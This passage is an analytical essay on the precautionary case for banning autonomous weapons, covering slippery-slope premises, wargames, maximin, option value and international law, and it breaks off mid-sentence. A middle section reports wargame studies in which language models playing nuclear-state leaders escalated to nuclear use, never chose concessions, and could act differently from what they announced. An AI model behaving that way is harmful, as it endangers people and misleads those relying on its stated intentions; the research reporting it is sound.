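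Supporters of a ban can reasonably answer that it could make autonomous weapons scarcer and more expensive, even if it didn't eliminate them. A workshop can convert dozens of drones, but factories that make hundreds of thousands depend on large military orders, and weapons made on that scale reach other users through exports, theft and capture. The ban would have this effect only if the main producers joined and obeyed it, and they are the states with the most to gain from staying out.

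Some limits can be worthwhile even between rivals. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop game run by two American research centres, CNAS and the Hoover Institution. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Those rules were meant to prevent collisions and unwanted escalation, so following them would require a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon.

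### Sunk costs and the Collingridge dilemma

An army that relies on autonomous weapons will train fewer pilots and gunners, buy equipment that works with the new systems and write its war plans around them. Companies will build businesses around the weapons, and officers will build careers. To withdraw the weapons later, the army would have to rebuild what they replaced, possibly while its rivals kept their own autonomous weapons.

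Weapons also become harder to redesign once they are in use. According to Ruigrok, Bode argues that engineers can make only limited changes to a system at that stage, so they must decide during design and testing how a person can understand and question its output.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say where it should go. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing course is slow and expensive. A city could easily have restricted cars in 1900, for example, but few people then foresaw smog or suburbs that nobody could leave without driving.

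The dilemma supports premise 4 without relying on any forecast about engineering. But it also creates a problem for an early ban, because drafters know least about what to prohibit when a ban is easiest to adopt. Someone who pictured humanoid soldiers in 2012 might have written a rule that missed small quadcopters.

Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. He did not conclude that society should stop every technology until it understands the effects. Following his advice would mean comparing how hard it is to undo a permission with how hard it is to undo a ban, a question covered in "Rules for deciding when the odds are unknown".

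The dilemma describes a tendency, with exceptions. Many states gave up landmines and cluster munitions after using them for decades, although several of the largest military powers did not. There is therefore good support for saying that autonomous weapons would be harder to control later, but saying it would be too late is an exaggeration.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues had already given up on a full ban by 2024, which is one piece of evidence for premise 4. They wrote that the time to discuss one seemed "increasingly in the past" because the major powers had committed themselves to the weapons. Such judgements can also be self-fulfilling, since a ban becomes less likely when its natural supporters stop asking for one.

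### The dangers at the end of these routes

#### Mass attacks by cheap swarms

If every drone needs a pilot, the number of trained pilots limits the size of an attack. Drones that find their own targets remove this limit, so an attacker needs only enough drones and a way to launch them. A December 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, uses the term "strategic swarms" for large groups of autonomous drones whose combined effect could resemble that of a weapon of mass destruction.

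A swarm could also do harm by mistake. Human Rights Watch warns that one weapon's malfunction could set off a massive action by the whole swarm, followed by a response in kind.

#### Escalation faster than people can intervene

Some Chinese scholars write about a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans about "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021). Both terms describe combat so fast that commanders have to hand control to machines to keep up. Leaders might then be unable to manage escalation and might find it harder to end the war.

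However, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that human decisions stay central even when both sides have AI, and that not knowing what an adversary's algorithms could do increased the risk of escalation only once fighting had begun. These findings suggest that machine error is less likely to start a war, but they do little to ease concern about escalation in a war already under way.

#### Force that needs few human participants

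Soldiers can refuse orders. Human Rights Watch argues that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who tells them to fire on their own people, and that a leader with autonomous weapons would not have to fear this.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons cause no more civilian casualties than conventional warfare. They still expect more wars, because an aggressor would lose fewer of its own soldiers and so face less opposition at home. The weaker side might turn to terrorism or assassination, since it could no longer deter an invader by inflicting casualties. With fewer people on the battlefield, there would also be fewer witnesses to war crimes.

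Unlike the others, this danger grows as the weapons improve, so testing would not remove it. But it is unclear how much of it comes from autonomy. Human Rights Watch itself points out that remotely operated weapons already keep soldiers out of danger. Autonomy increases the danger most where a remote force would still need thousands of operators, any of whom could refuse orders or talk to a journalist.

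### What happened in RAND's wargame

Researchers can't observe a war between two heavily automated armies, so they have used games to study how one might escalate. The American research organisation RAND published the best-known example in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where China dominates the region and everyone has autonomous weapons.

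The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a turn-by-turn account:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, with limited effect.
2. Japan and the United States held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China merely watched.
3. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
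4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard. These were the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory. The Americans said that, had the game continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

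Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. According to RAND's summary, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The turn-by-turn account suggests that other causes mattered at least as much. The Americans misread a move that an AI had recommended. China may have thought it safe to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft. Then Japan and the United States decided to sink a crewed submarine. The fully autonomous missile defences, which came closest to the weapons limited permission would allow, caused no escalation during the exercise.

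Two other results bear on premise 3. Players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to show resolve, and governments would have the same reason to loosen their own limits during a crisis. Japan and the United States, which kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines into danger, took the less escalatory approach but lost the initiative to China. An army could conclude from this that it should hand more decisions to machines.

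This was one exploratory game about an imagined future, and its outcome depended on who played. Without a matching game with crewed forces, nobody can say how much of the escalation was due to autonomy.

### Wargames played by language models

More recent studies replace human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams of national security experts, 107 people in all, with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the people. Fujimoto and Benz cite another 2024 study in which all five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly.

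Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a random "accident" built into the game escalated to full-scale war. Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options involving a concession.

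GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in all of the games with a time limit. Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one setting and be dangerous in another. However, the games with time limits also used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

The rules probably explain part of the result, because they rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings.

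*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger study, had less alarming results. The researchers put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varied the wording and the country that the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The share of answers choosing either to threaten or to use them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

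The models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The rate of nuclear threats or use also varied by country, averaging 31% across the models when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

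The study is limited because the models had to pick from a fixed list that left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Nobody gave the same questions to human experts either, so we can't tell whether people would have been more careful or more consistent.

The two studies conflict less than the figures of 95% and 2% suggest. Payne counted games, some of which lasted 40 turns, in which either of two players could use nuclear weapons on any turn. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to separate questions. Still, the difference shows how much these results depend on the set-up.

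Neither study is about autonomous weapons. The language models played leaders or advised them, while a different kind of software guides small attack drones. The results give good reason to worry about generals who rely on language models in a crisis. They support premise 2 indirectly, as evidence that automated decisions can escalate unexpectedly. They have no bearing on premise 3, because neither study tested whether permitting one weapon leads armies to adopt a worse one.

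### How slippery is the slope?

Premise 3 is a slippery-slope argument. Such arguments are not always fallacies, but they need evidence that each step makes the next more likely. It also helps to estimate the probability of each step, because the final outcome can be unlikely even if every step is likely.

Suppose the path to mass swarm attacks has four steps. Armies use a permitted weapon outside its limits, rivals copy it, armies turn the copies against people in cities, and attempts to restore the limits fail. If each step has a probability of 0.7 and the steps are independent, the probability of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24, so the full sequence is unlikely even though each step is likely.

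The steps are probably not independent, though. Intense rivalry between great powers would make all of them more likely. Suppose intense rivalry and calmer relations are equally likely, and each step has a probability of 0.9 under intense rivalry and 0.5 under calmer relations. The average for each step is still 0.7, but the probability of all four is now the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.5⁴, which is about 0.36. If a single cause determined every step, that probability could be as high as 0.7.

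There may also be more than one path. If five independent paths each had a probability of 0.24, the chance that at least one reached the bottom would be about 0.75. The paths described above overlap considerably, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, refuting one of them does not refute premise 3.

If rivalry is the common cause of every step, however, it may drive armies to the same outcome without permission. This is a problem for opponents of permission, because premise 3 depends on how much difference permission makes. Nobody has good estimates of the probabilities, but suppose, with invented numbers, that armies would reach mass swarms with a probability of 0.31 if states refused permission and 0.36 if they granted it. The danger would be serious either way, but refusing permission would reduce it by only five percentage points. Evidence of a powerful arms race can therefore make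 the progression to mass swarms look more likely while weakening the case that permission causes it.

### Strawser's reply

In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted drones against the objection that they would lead to autonomous weapons. He replied that a permissible step does not become wrong because someone may take a wrong step after it. In his view, if using a piloted drone is right, we should use it and refuse autonomous weapons later.

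This argument works well against the claim that a ship's crew does wrong by defending itself with an automatic gun, but it works less well for a government deciding on a policy, because a government has to consider what its decision will lead other people to do. Selling a rifle is usually permissible, but not if the seller has good reason to think the buyer will murder someone with it.

Strawser's advice also depends on governments still being able to refuse later, which contradicts premise 4. If governments do lose control, the first step may be the last one they can easily refuse. If they keep it, Strawser is right, and they can permit the harmless weapons and stop there.

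Events since 2010 have supported the objection more than his reply. In Ukraine, engineers are adding autonomy to small drones that began as remotely piloted weapons. The objectors were right that piloted drones would lead toward autonomous weapons, but this does not show that banning piloted drones would have been wise or possible.

### Limits that held

Some limits on automation have lasted for decades. The Phalanx gun has defended warships since about 1980. Its role has widened beyond missiles, but it is still mainly a short-range defence supervised by a crew, and navies have not let similar guns move around searching for people to target.

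In the early 1990s the US Navy withdrew a weapon that searched for its own targets. It was a 1980s version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly to an area beyond the horizon and look for enemy ships. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that naval officers had doubts about firing a missile at a distant ship when they could not be sure what else it would find.

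Nuclear weapons are the most important case. Computers have helped to detect missile attacks since the Cold War, yet Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't fully check these statements, but decades of automated warning have not led these governments to announce automated launch.

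In each of these cases the military had its own reasons to keep the limit. A ship's captain doesn't want to sink a neutral freighter, and no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war. Militaries have less reason to keep such a limit on small attack drones, because a mistake with one does little harm to the army that launched it, and keeping a pilot in control requires a radio link that the enemy can jam.

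## Rules for deciding when the odds are unknown

The last premise in the case against permitting autonomous weapons is that people should act before there is proof when a possible harm is serious enough and they are losing control. People follow a rule like this when they insure their homes. But insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and nobody has similar figures for weapons that do not exist yet.

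Decision theorists distinguish three situations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. Under "risk", we know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, as with house fires. Under "uncertainty", we know the possible outcomes but have no meaningful probabilities for them, as with mass attacks by cheap drones. Under "ignorance", we do not know all the possible outcomes.

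Technological unforeseeability includes some ignorance, since there may be future weapons nobody has imagined. Most of the rules below cannot deal with ignorance, because they work by comparing a list of outcomes. They can support an early ban only based on dangers people can already describe.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

People who invoke the precautionary principle may mean any of these claims:

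- **Uncertainty does not excuse inaction.** This is the Rio Declaration's version. Governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action against a serious threat.
- **An uncertain threat calls for action.** About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread Statement in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect.
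- **Whoever wants to proceed must prove safety.** The Wingspread Statement also puts the burden of proof on those who propose the activity.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote in their 2013 memorandum that a party planning a possibly harmful act must show that the act is harmless. They then applied the Rio conditions, and quoted the Wingspread Statement because, as they acknowledged, the Rio wording does not compel anyone to act.

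The Rio version of the precautionary principle is too weak for the argument. It only rules out lack of proof as a reason to wait, so a government could accept it and still oppose a ban because it expects limited permission to work or thinks a ban would do more harm. The philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, but he reports that critics call this version trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

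The burden-of-proof version, which bans a weapon until it is proved safe, is too strong, at least for future technology. Nobody can prove the safety of a weapon that nobody has designed, so "not now" would become "never", whatever the evidence. Defenders of the rule usually ask for less than absolute proof, and this milder demand has an advantage when applied to a particular weapon. Armies and manufacturers hold the test results. Requiring them to show that the weapon is safe enough before it is permitted gives them a reason to collect evidence, whereas permitting it until somebody else proves it dangerous gives them a reason not to look for problems. The requirement helps with uncertainty about how the weapon itself will behave, but it cannot settle what permitting it will lead to in twenty years.

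The argument needs both the claim that an uncertain threat calls for action and limits on that claim. Without those limits, any frightening story about a technology would justify a ban.

### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities, so it is a natural way to state the idea of precaution precisely.

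Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with one worth either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin takes the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, and so gives up a chance of 15 to avoid the risk of getting one point less. This would be absurd if we knew that the 15 had a probability of 99%.

Stephen Gardiner restricted the maximin rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), using conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. He argues that we should follow maximin only if we have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and would otherwise face unacceptable outcomes. The threats must also be realistic.

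Gardiner's probability condition for using maximin, that estimates are either missing or extremely insecure, holds for some of the dangers of autonomous weapons. It doesn't hold for the risk that a drone's software will mistake a child for a soldier, because engineers can measure how often that happens. It does hold for the risk that permitting these weapons now will lead to mass swarm attacks, because nobody can measure that likelihood and any estimate would be extremely insecure.

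Whether decision-makers care about gains above the safe minimum depends on who they are. A country that nobody threatens may have little use for autonomous drones, but Ukraine, whose drone pilots lose their radio links to Russian jamming, has a great deal to gain. If the weapons turned out to spare civilians, the gains would include those lives, and it would be strange to care little about them. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. On that reading, a government could value the gains and still refuse them, but it would have to believe that no number of lives saved in ordinary battles could outweigh the danger of a massacre.

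The condition about unacceptable outcomes looks easy to meet, because a swarm that kills everyone it finds in a city is unacceptable. The threat is also fairly realistic, since it builds on existing cheap drones and target-recognition software. But maximin favours a ban only if the worst outcome under the ban is better than the worst outcome under permission. A state outside the treaty could build the swarm anyway and send it against a country that had given up its own automated defences. The worst outcome under the ban would then be at least as bad as under permission, and someone following maximin would have no reason to choose the ban.

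According to Steel's summary, Gardiner's conditions require that the precaution be sure to prevent the catastrophe, but a ban on autonomous weapons might not prevent it. Supporters of a ban could exempt defences such as the Phalanx, so that a country obeying it could still shoot down incoming drones. This would make the worst case less bad, though still dangerous.

#### Counting what we give up

Some economists prefer a rule called minimax regret. For each option, we work out how far it falls short of the best available one in each possible state of the world, then pick the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the example of a dying lake to show how this rule can conflict with maximin. Adding iron acetate may save the lake, may be unnecessary or may fail. Hansson values the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water at −5 and the death of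 the lake at −12.

| | Iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add it | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin we do nothing, and under minimax regret we add the chemical. Each rule has defenders who call it precautionary, so the advice to be precautionary doesn't settle what to do about the lake.

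For autonomous weapons, minimax regret has the advantage of counting the people a banned weapon might have saved. It would still favour a ban if permitting the weapons could lead to a much larger loss. However, we would need to put numbers on both losses, which maximin does not require.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) examines why worst cases should get special attention. One explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. Another is risk avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. The article argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, the case for caution about autonomous weapons comes mainly from how terrible the worst outcomes are. Ignorance of the odds would matter less than opponents of permission suggest, and better forecasts would not remove the reason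 for caution.

### Sunstein's objection and two replies

Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong duty to act against uncertain threats is "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk and would have to be rejected. Permitting autonomous weapons risks mass attacks, but banning them risks leaving soldiers with less accurate weapons or a country with weaker defences. A rule that forbids permitting them because of an unproven threat would therefore also forbid a ban.

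Sunstein accepts acting before there is certainty. He thinks even a low risk may justify regulation, and he compares sensible precautions to insurance. But he rejects the belief that precaution alone is enough to decide between two risky options.

He attributes the rule's popularity to psychology. People worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and films have made killer robots easy to imagine. They also dislike losses more than missed gains, so a civilian killed by a machine may trouble them more than a civilian whom a machine would have saved. And they often overlook the side effects of regulation, such as which weapons an army would use instead of the banned one. These biases could affect anyone's view of autonomous weapons, but they do not show that the fears are mistaken.

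Gardiner's conditions prevent maximin from recommending both permission and its opposite by limiting the rule to cases where the cautious option has an acceptable worst case. Steel replies that this makes the rule safe but not very useful, since almost any sensible rule would favour a precaution that has only minor drawbacks and is certain to prevent a catastrophe. The hard cases are those where the precaution has serious drawbacks or may fail, and a ban on autonomous weapons is one of them. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's project altogether. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation, claims that they match our intuitions better than his principle does, and denies that they share a single core.

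Steel's own solution is to adjust the principle to each case. A usable version specifies a harm, an amount of evidence and a precaution, and has to pass two tests:

- **Consistency:** The same version must not also recommend against the precaution.
- **Efficiency:** Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, we should prefer the less costly.

The rule "if a weapon might cause irreversible harm, ban it" fails the consistency test because a ban might also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of someone hit by an inaccurate shell that a more precise autonomous weapon could have replaced. We could raise the standard of evidence and narrow the harm, so that the rule becomes "if there is a credible path from a weapon to mass killing, ban it". An opponent of the ban would then have to describe an equally credible path from the ban to mass killing, such as an aggressor ignoring the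 treaty and overwhelming a country without automated defences. If that path is credible, this version fails too.

A ban limited to weapons that seek out and attack people does better on Steel's tests than one that also covers anti-missile guns. It is much harder to describe how the narrower ban could lead to mass killing, and it does better on the efficiency test because it has fewer drawbacks. An absolute ban would be justified only if the narrower one could not achieve the same safety, for instance if armies would use the permitted weapons to get around it. Applying Steel's tests therefore still depends on whether armies would keep to the limits, which cannot be settled by precautionary reasoning.

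Steel applies the same reasoning to war. Precaution could not justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq if no version of the precautionary principle could consistently have recommended it. The example is a useful warning because people can also cite fear of a rival's future weapons as a reason to attack first.

Other philosophers have replied to Sunstein that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel rejects this as a defence of environmental regulation, because regulating is also an action and may do harm. The reply is stronger when a government is deciding about its own weapons. If the government deploys a drone that kills a family, it has killed them, but if it keeps the drone in storage and fails to stop an enemy, the enemy has done the killing. Many people think this difference matters. But it gives a government a stronger reason to restrain itself than to forbid other countries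 from using the weapons to defend themselves.

The historical record also favours precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel examined past decisions about health and the environment and found that delay had often led to serious and lasting harm. Many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved either no regulation or measures that were easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharine. He attributes the pattern to an imbalance of power in which influential people gain from an activity now, while the harm is uncertain or falls on people far away. Weapons programmes fit this description well, but excessive precaution may do more harm in their case, since a country that gives up a useful weapon risks more than a company that has to print a label.

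### The value of keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave a reason for caution that does not depend on fear of the worst case. If a decision is irreversible and we expect to learn more, waiting has an extra benefit, called option value, because it lets us use what we learn. For example, a country that waits to fell a rainforest can keep it if somebody discovers a better use for it, and can still fell it later if nobody does.

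In an example with invented numbers, permitting an autonomous weapon now yields a value of 10. The technology later proves good with probability 0.8 or bad with probability 0.2. From then on, permission is worth 20 if the technology is good and −100 if it is bad. Without permission, the value is 0.

| Policy | Total if good | Total if bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now, with no way back | 30 | −90 | 6 |
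| Wait, learn, and permit only if good | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Permit now and withdraw on bad news | 30 | 10 | 26 |
| Wait but learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We get the expected value by multiplying each total by its probability and adding the results. For irreversible permission, this is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−90) = 6. If the government learns nothing by waiting, it will still refuse permission later, because permitting then would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4.

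A government that takes learning into account compares 6 with 16 and waits, even if it isn't unusually afraid of bad outcomes. If it ignored learning, it would compare 6 with 0 and permit the weapon.

Choosing between waiting and irreversible permission doesn't require exact odds. Waiting gives up a benefit of 10 now but avoids a loss of 100 if the technology is bad, so it is better than irreversible permission whenever the probability of a bad result is above 0.1. People who can't agree on a precise probability might still agree that it is more than one in ten.

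#### What if permission can be withdrawn?

The case for waiting in this example depends entirely on permission being irreversible. If the government can reliably withdraw permission after bad news, permitting is worth 26 and waiting 16. Permitting is also better under maximin, since its worst total is 10 and the worst total for waiting is 0.

Real permissions are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that after bad news the government has a probability *r* of withdrawing the weapon before it does any damage. Permission is then worth 6 + 20*r*, which is more than 16 when *r* is above 0.5. The argument therefore requires only that control become unreliable later, rather than impossible, and how unreliable depends on the size of the danger. If the bad result were worth −1,000 instead of −100, permission would beat waiting only if withdrawal worked more than 95% of the time.

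Weapons that spread easily have a low *r*. A government can recall its own drones, but not the copies that other countries and armed groups have made. A gun fixed to a warship is much easier to withdraw.

#### What if waiting teaches nothing?

Waiting is worth 16 only because the government learns the truth. If it learns the truth with probability *s*, and otherwise keeps refusing permission, waiting is worth 16*s*. Waiting is then better than irreversible permission only if *s* is above 0.375.

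Governments can learn some things about an autonomous weapon without using it, by testing how often it misidentifies people and studying wars in which other countries use similar weapons. But tests cannot show how rivals will respond or whether armies will loosen their limits on the weapon's use. If governments can learn those things only by permitting such weapons, waiting keeps the choice open but does not help them decide.

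Supporters of a moratorium should therefore say how they plan to learn more during it. The organisation Article 36 (2017) proposed that the CCW regularly review developments in science and technology, partly as a precaution. The economist Alan Randall would require less evidence of a threat before acting if the remedy is likely to produce more evidence. By that standard, a moratorium with shared test results is easier to justify than one in which everyone simply waits.

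#### What if a rival does not wait?

Suppose a rival deploys the weapon during the wait with probability *q*, and the waiting country then loses 40. If permission would have prevented that loss, waiting is now worth 16 − 40*q*, which falls below 6, the value of irreversible permission, once *q* exceeds 0.25. A country that is fairly sure its rival will deploy the weapon should then permit it, even though both countries might be better off if neither did.

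This makes a treaty more attractive than restraint by one country, provided the treaty lowers *q*. The result also depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome is valued at −1,000, irreversible permission is worth −174, and waiting is still better even if the rival is certain to deploy.

#### A ban can close options too

In the example, a ban that nobody could ever lift would be worth 0, less than even irreversible permission. Option value, like the rest of the argument from uncertainty, therefore supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban.

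### Borrowing from environmental law

Lawyers have long dealt with factories, dams and chemicals whose effects nobody fully knew in advance. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos would therefore bring principles of international environmental law into weapons reviews, and they think existing law already allows this.

Bhuta and Pantazopoulos make their proposal because, in their view, people in the debate tend to define an autonomous weapon as a machine that finds and attacks targets while fully obeying international humanitarian law, and then argue about whether it would violate human dignity. They call this machine a "fantastic ideal type". A lawyer can only reply that it is legal if the engineers' claims are true. They would rather ask what the law requires of the people who design, test and authorise a weapon before anyone uses it.

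The concern was still current in 2025, when Bhuta warned in a *Nature* interview that countries rushing to adopt autonomous systems may overlook crucial safeguards (Fleming, 2025, *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*).

Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, names three principles that could help decide who is responsible for harm: prevention, precaution and "the polluter pays", under which whoever causes damage pays for it. He also wants governments to exercise due diligence, the care that a well-run government would reasonably take. He derives duties from this, including designing weapons so that people can take part in difficult judgements, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive.

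Due diligence has precedents in the law on weapons. In 1872 a tribunal held Britain responsible for failing to stop the construction of a warship for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Saxon also cites the Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988. The ship's defence system worked as intended, but its display did not show the crew whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay Iran nearly $132 million.

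These precedents would help after an autonomous weapon had killed someone, and the prospect of paying might make governments more careful. They are weaker support for an early ban, because nobody in either case had to guess what kinds of weapons might exist decades later, and because a settlement is not a court's ruling on what the law requires.

### Setting a threshold for risk

Another approach is to decide how much risk is acceptable and regulate the weapons that exceed it. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a method that climate scientists use. They assess a weapon's hazards, who is exposed to them, how vulnerable those people are and what safeguards exist. They then use a grid of severity and likelihood to rate each possible harm as negligible, low, high or extreme.

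Their illustrative grid rates a "major" harm with a likelihood of up to 20% as only "low", which would be alarming if the harm were a massacre. But they also adjust for the strength of the evidence. If the evidence behind an estimate is weak, a harm in the lowest band of likelihood may deserve the same rating as one in the next band with strong evidence. For a major harm, this raises the rating from "low" to "high".

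This adjustment takes our ignorance into account in a modest and precise way. It makes us more careful without making us treat every possible disaster as certain. However, the same adjustment should apply to the risks of regulation, which Blanchard and colleagues also include. One such risk is losing weapons that might have helped armies obey the law. The evidence about these risks is also weak.

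A threshold depends on values as well as probabilities. To weigh these, they use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (interference with a principle × importance of the principle) ÷ (benefit of the weapon × importance of the interest it serves)

The principle might be the protection of civilians, and the interest might be national security. If we give both the same importance and score the interference at 4 and the benefit at 2, the result is 2, which favours protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues decline to supply real scores because there is no agreement on them. They suggest that a forum representing governments, civilians, armed forces and humanitarian organisations should decide how much risk is tolerable, but admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the global community it would represent. Countries that expect to be attacked may tolerate risks that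 others would refuse.

### Does precaution bind states in weapons law?

Human Rights Watch and IHRC called the precautionary principle "a general principle of international law". If they were right, states might already have a duty to take precautions against autonomous weapons.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) similarly argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate artificial intelligence because AI might cause human extinction. Their best support comes from court rulings. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence and held that states must act on plausible indications of risk even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. In 2024 the tribunal wrote that states must take a precautionary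 approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. Courts in the European Union have also applied precaution to public health.

But these decisions are about the environment and health. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. They also cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found no authoritative decision by an international court recognising precaution as a general principle. So it is hard to claim that the principle already governs weapons.

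The duty to take feasible precautions under international humanitarian law has a similar name, but it applies to a particular attack, not to the future of a technology. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law came closer to the Rio Declaration, concluding that scientific uncertainty about a military operation's effects on the environment does not excuse the parties from taking precautions. That rule would cover a drone strike that might poison a river, but not the risk that drones will become easier to mass-produce.

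Campaigners also rely on the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. The clause counters the assumption that anything not prohibited is allowed, but it does not make uncertainty a reason for prohibition.

Even a binding duty of precaution would not specify what states had to do. A government could argue that it met the duty by testing its weapons, having a human supervise them and keeping them out of cities. To show that only a ban would be enough, its critics would have to prove that those limits were likely to fail.

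States can choose precaution even if international law does not already require it, since they often write treaties to create new duties. The lack of a legal duty matters more for governments that reject the argument. Critics who call them reckless still cannot credibly accuse them of breaking international law merely for refusing to ban a weapon whose dangers are unproven.

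## The objection that uncertainty is also a reason not to ban

If nobody can predict what autonomous weapons will become, nobody can rule out that they will spare civilians better than soldiers do. A government that bans them may be giving up this benefit without knowing it. The law professors Anderson and Waxman argued this in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* in 2013, a few months after Human Rights Watch first called for a ban. In their view, a ban trades the possible dangers of the weapons for "the real, if less visible, risk" of never developing more precise ones.

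Anderson and Waxman call waiting to see what happens shortsighted, because weapon designs and legal opinions become settled early and are then difficult to change. So they accept a version of premise 4, but conclude from it that governments should agree on standards, discuss them openly and review the legality of each weapon, rather than ban autonomous weapons by treaty.

*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) treats the precautionary case for a ban as a separate position. Its supporters accept that the weapons may be lawful but want to ban them, at least for the foreseeable future, because of risks "both known and unknown".

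### The benefits a ban might prevent

Anderson and Waxman think that software could, in some battles, misidentify fewer targets, estimate civilian harm more accurately and let armies use less force, though they don't claim to know this. They object that a ban on research would stop anyone, including later generations, from finding out. The lost benefits would also be hard to notice, because the people a good robot could have saved would look like ordinary casualties of war, while the victims of a badly designed one would be in the news.

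Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, gives more detailed reasons for optimism. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, starts from how badly people behave in war. Soldiers kill civilians out of revenge, fear, frustration or poor training, and 150 years of humanitarian law have not stopped them. A machine only has to do better than that, and Arkin thinks it eventually could:

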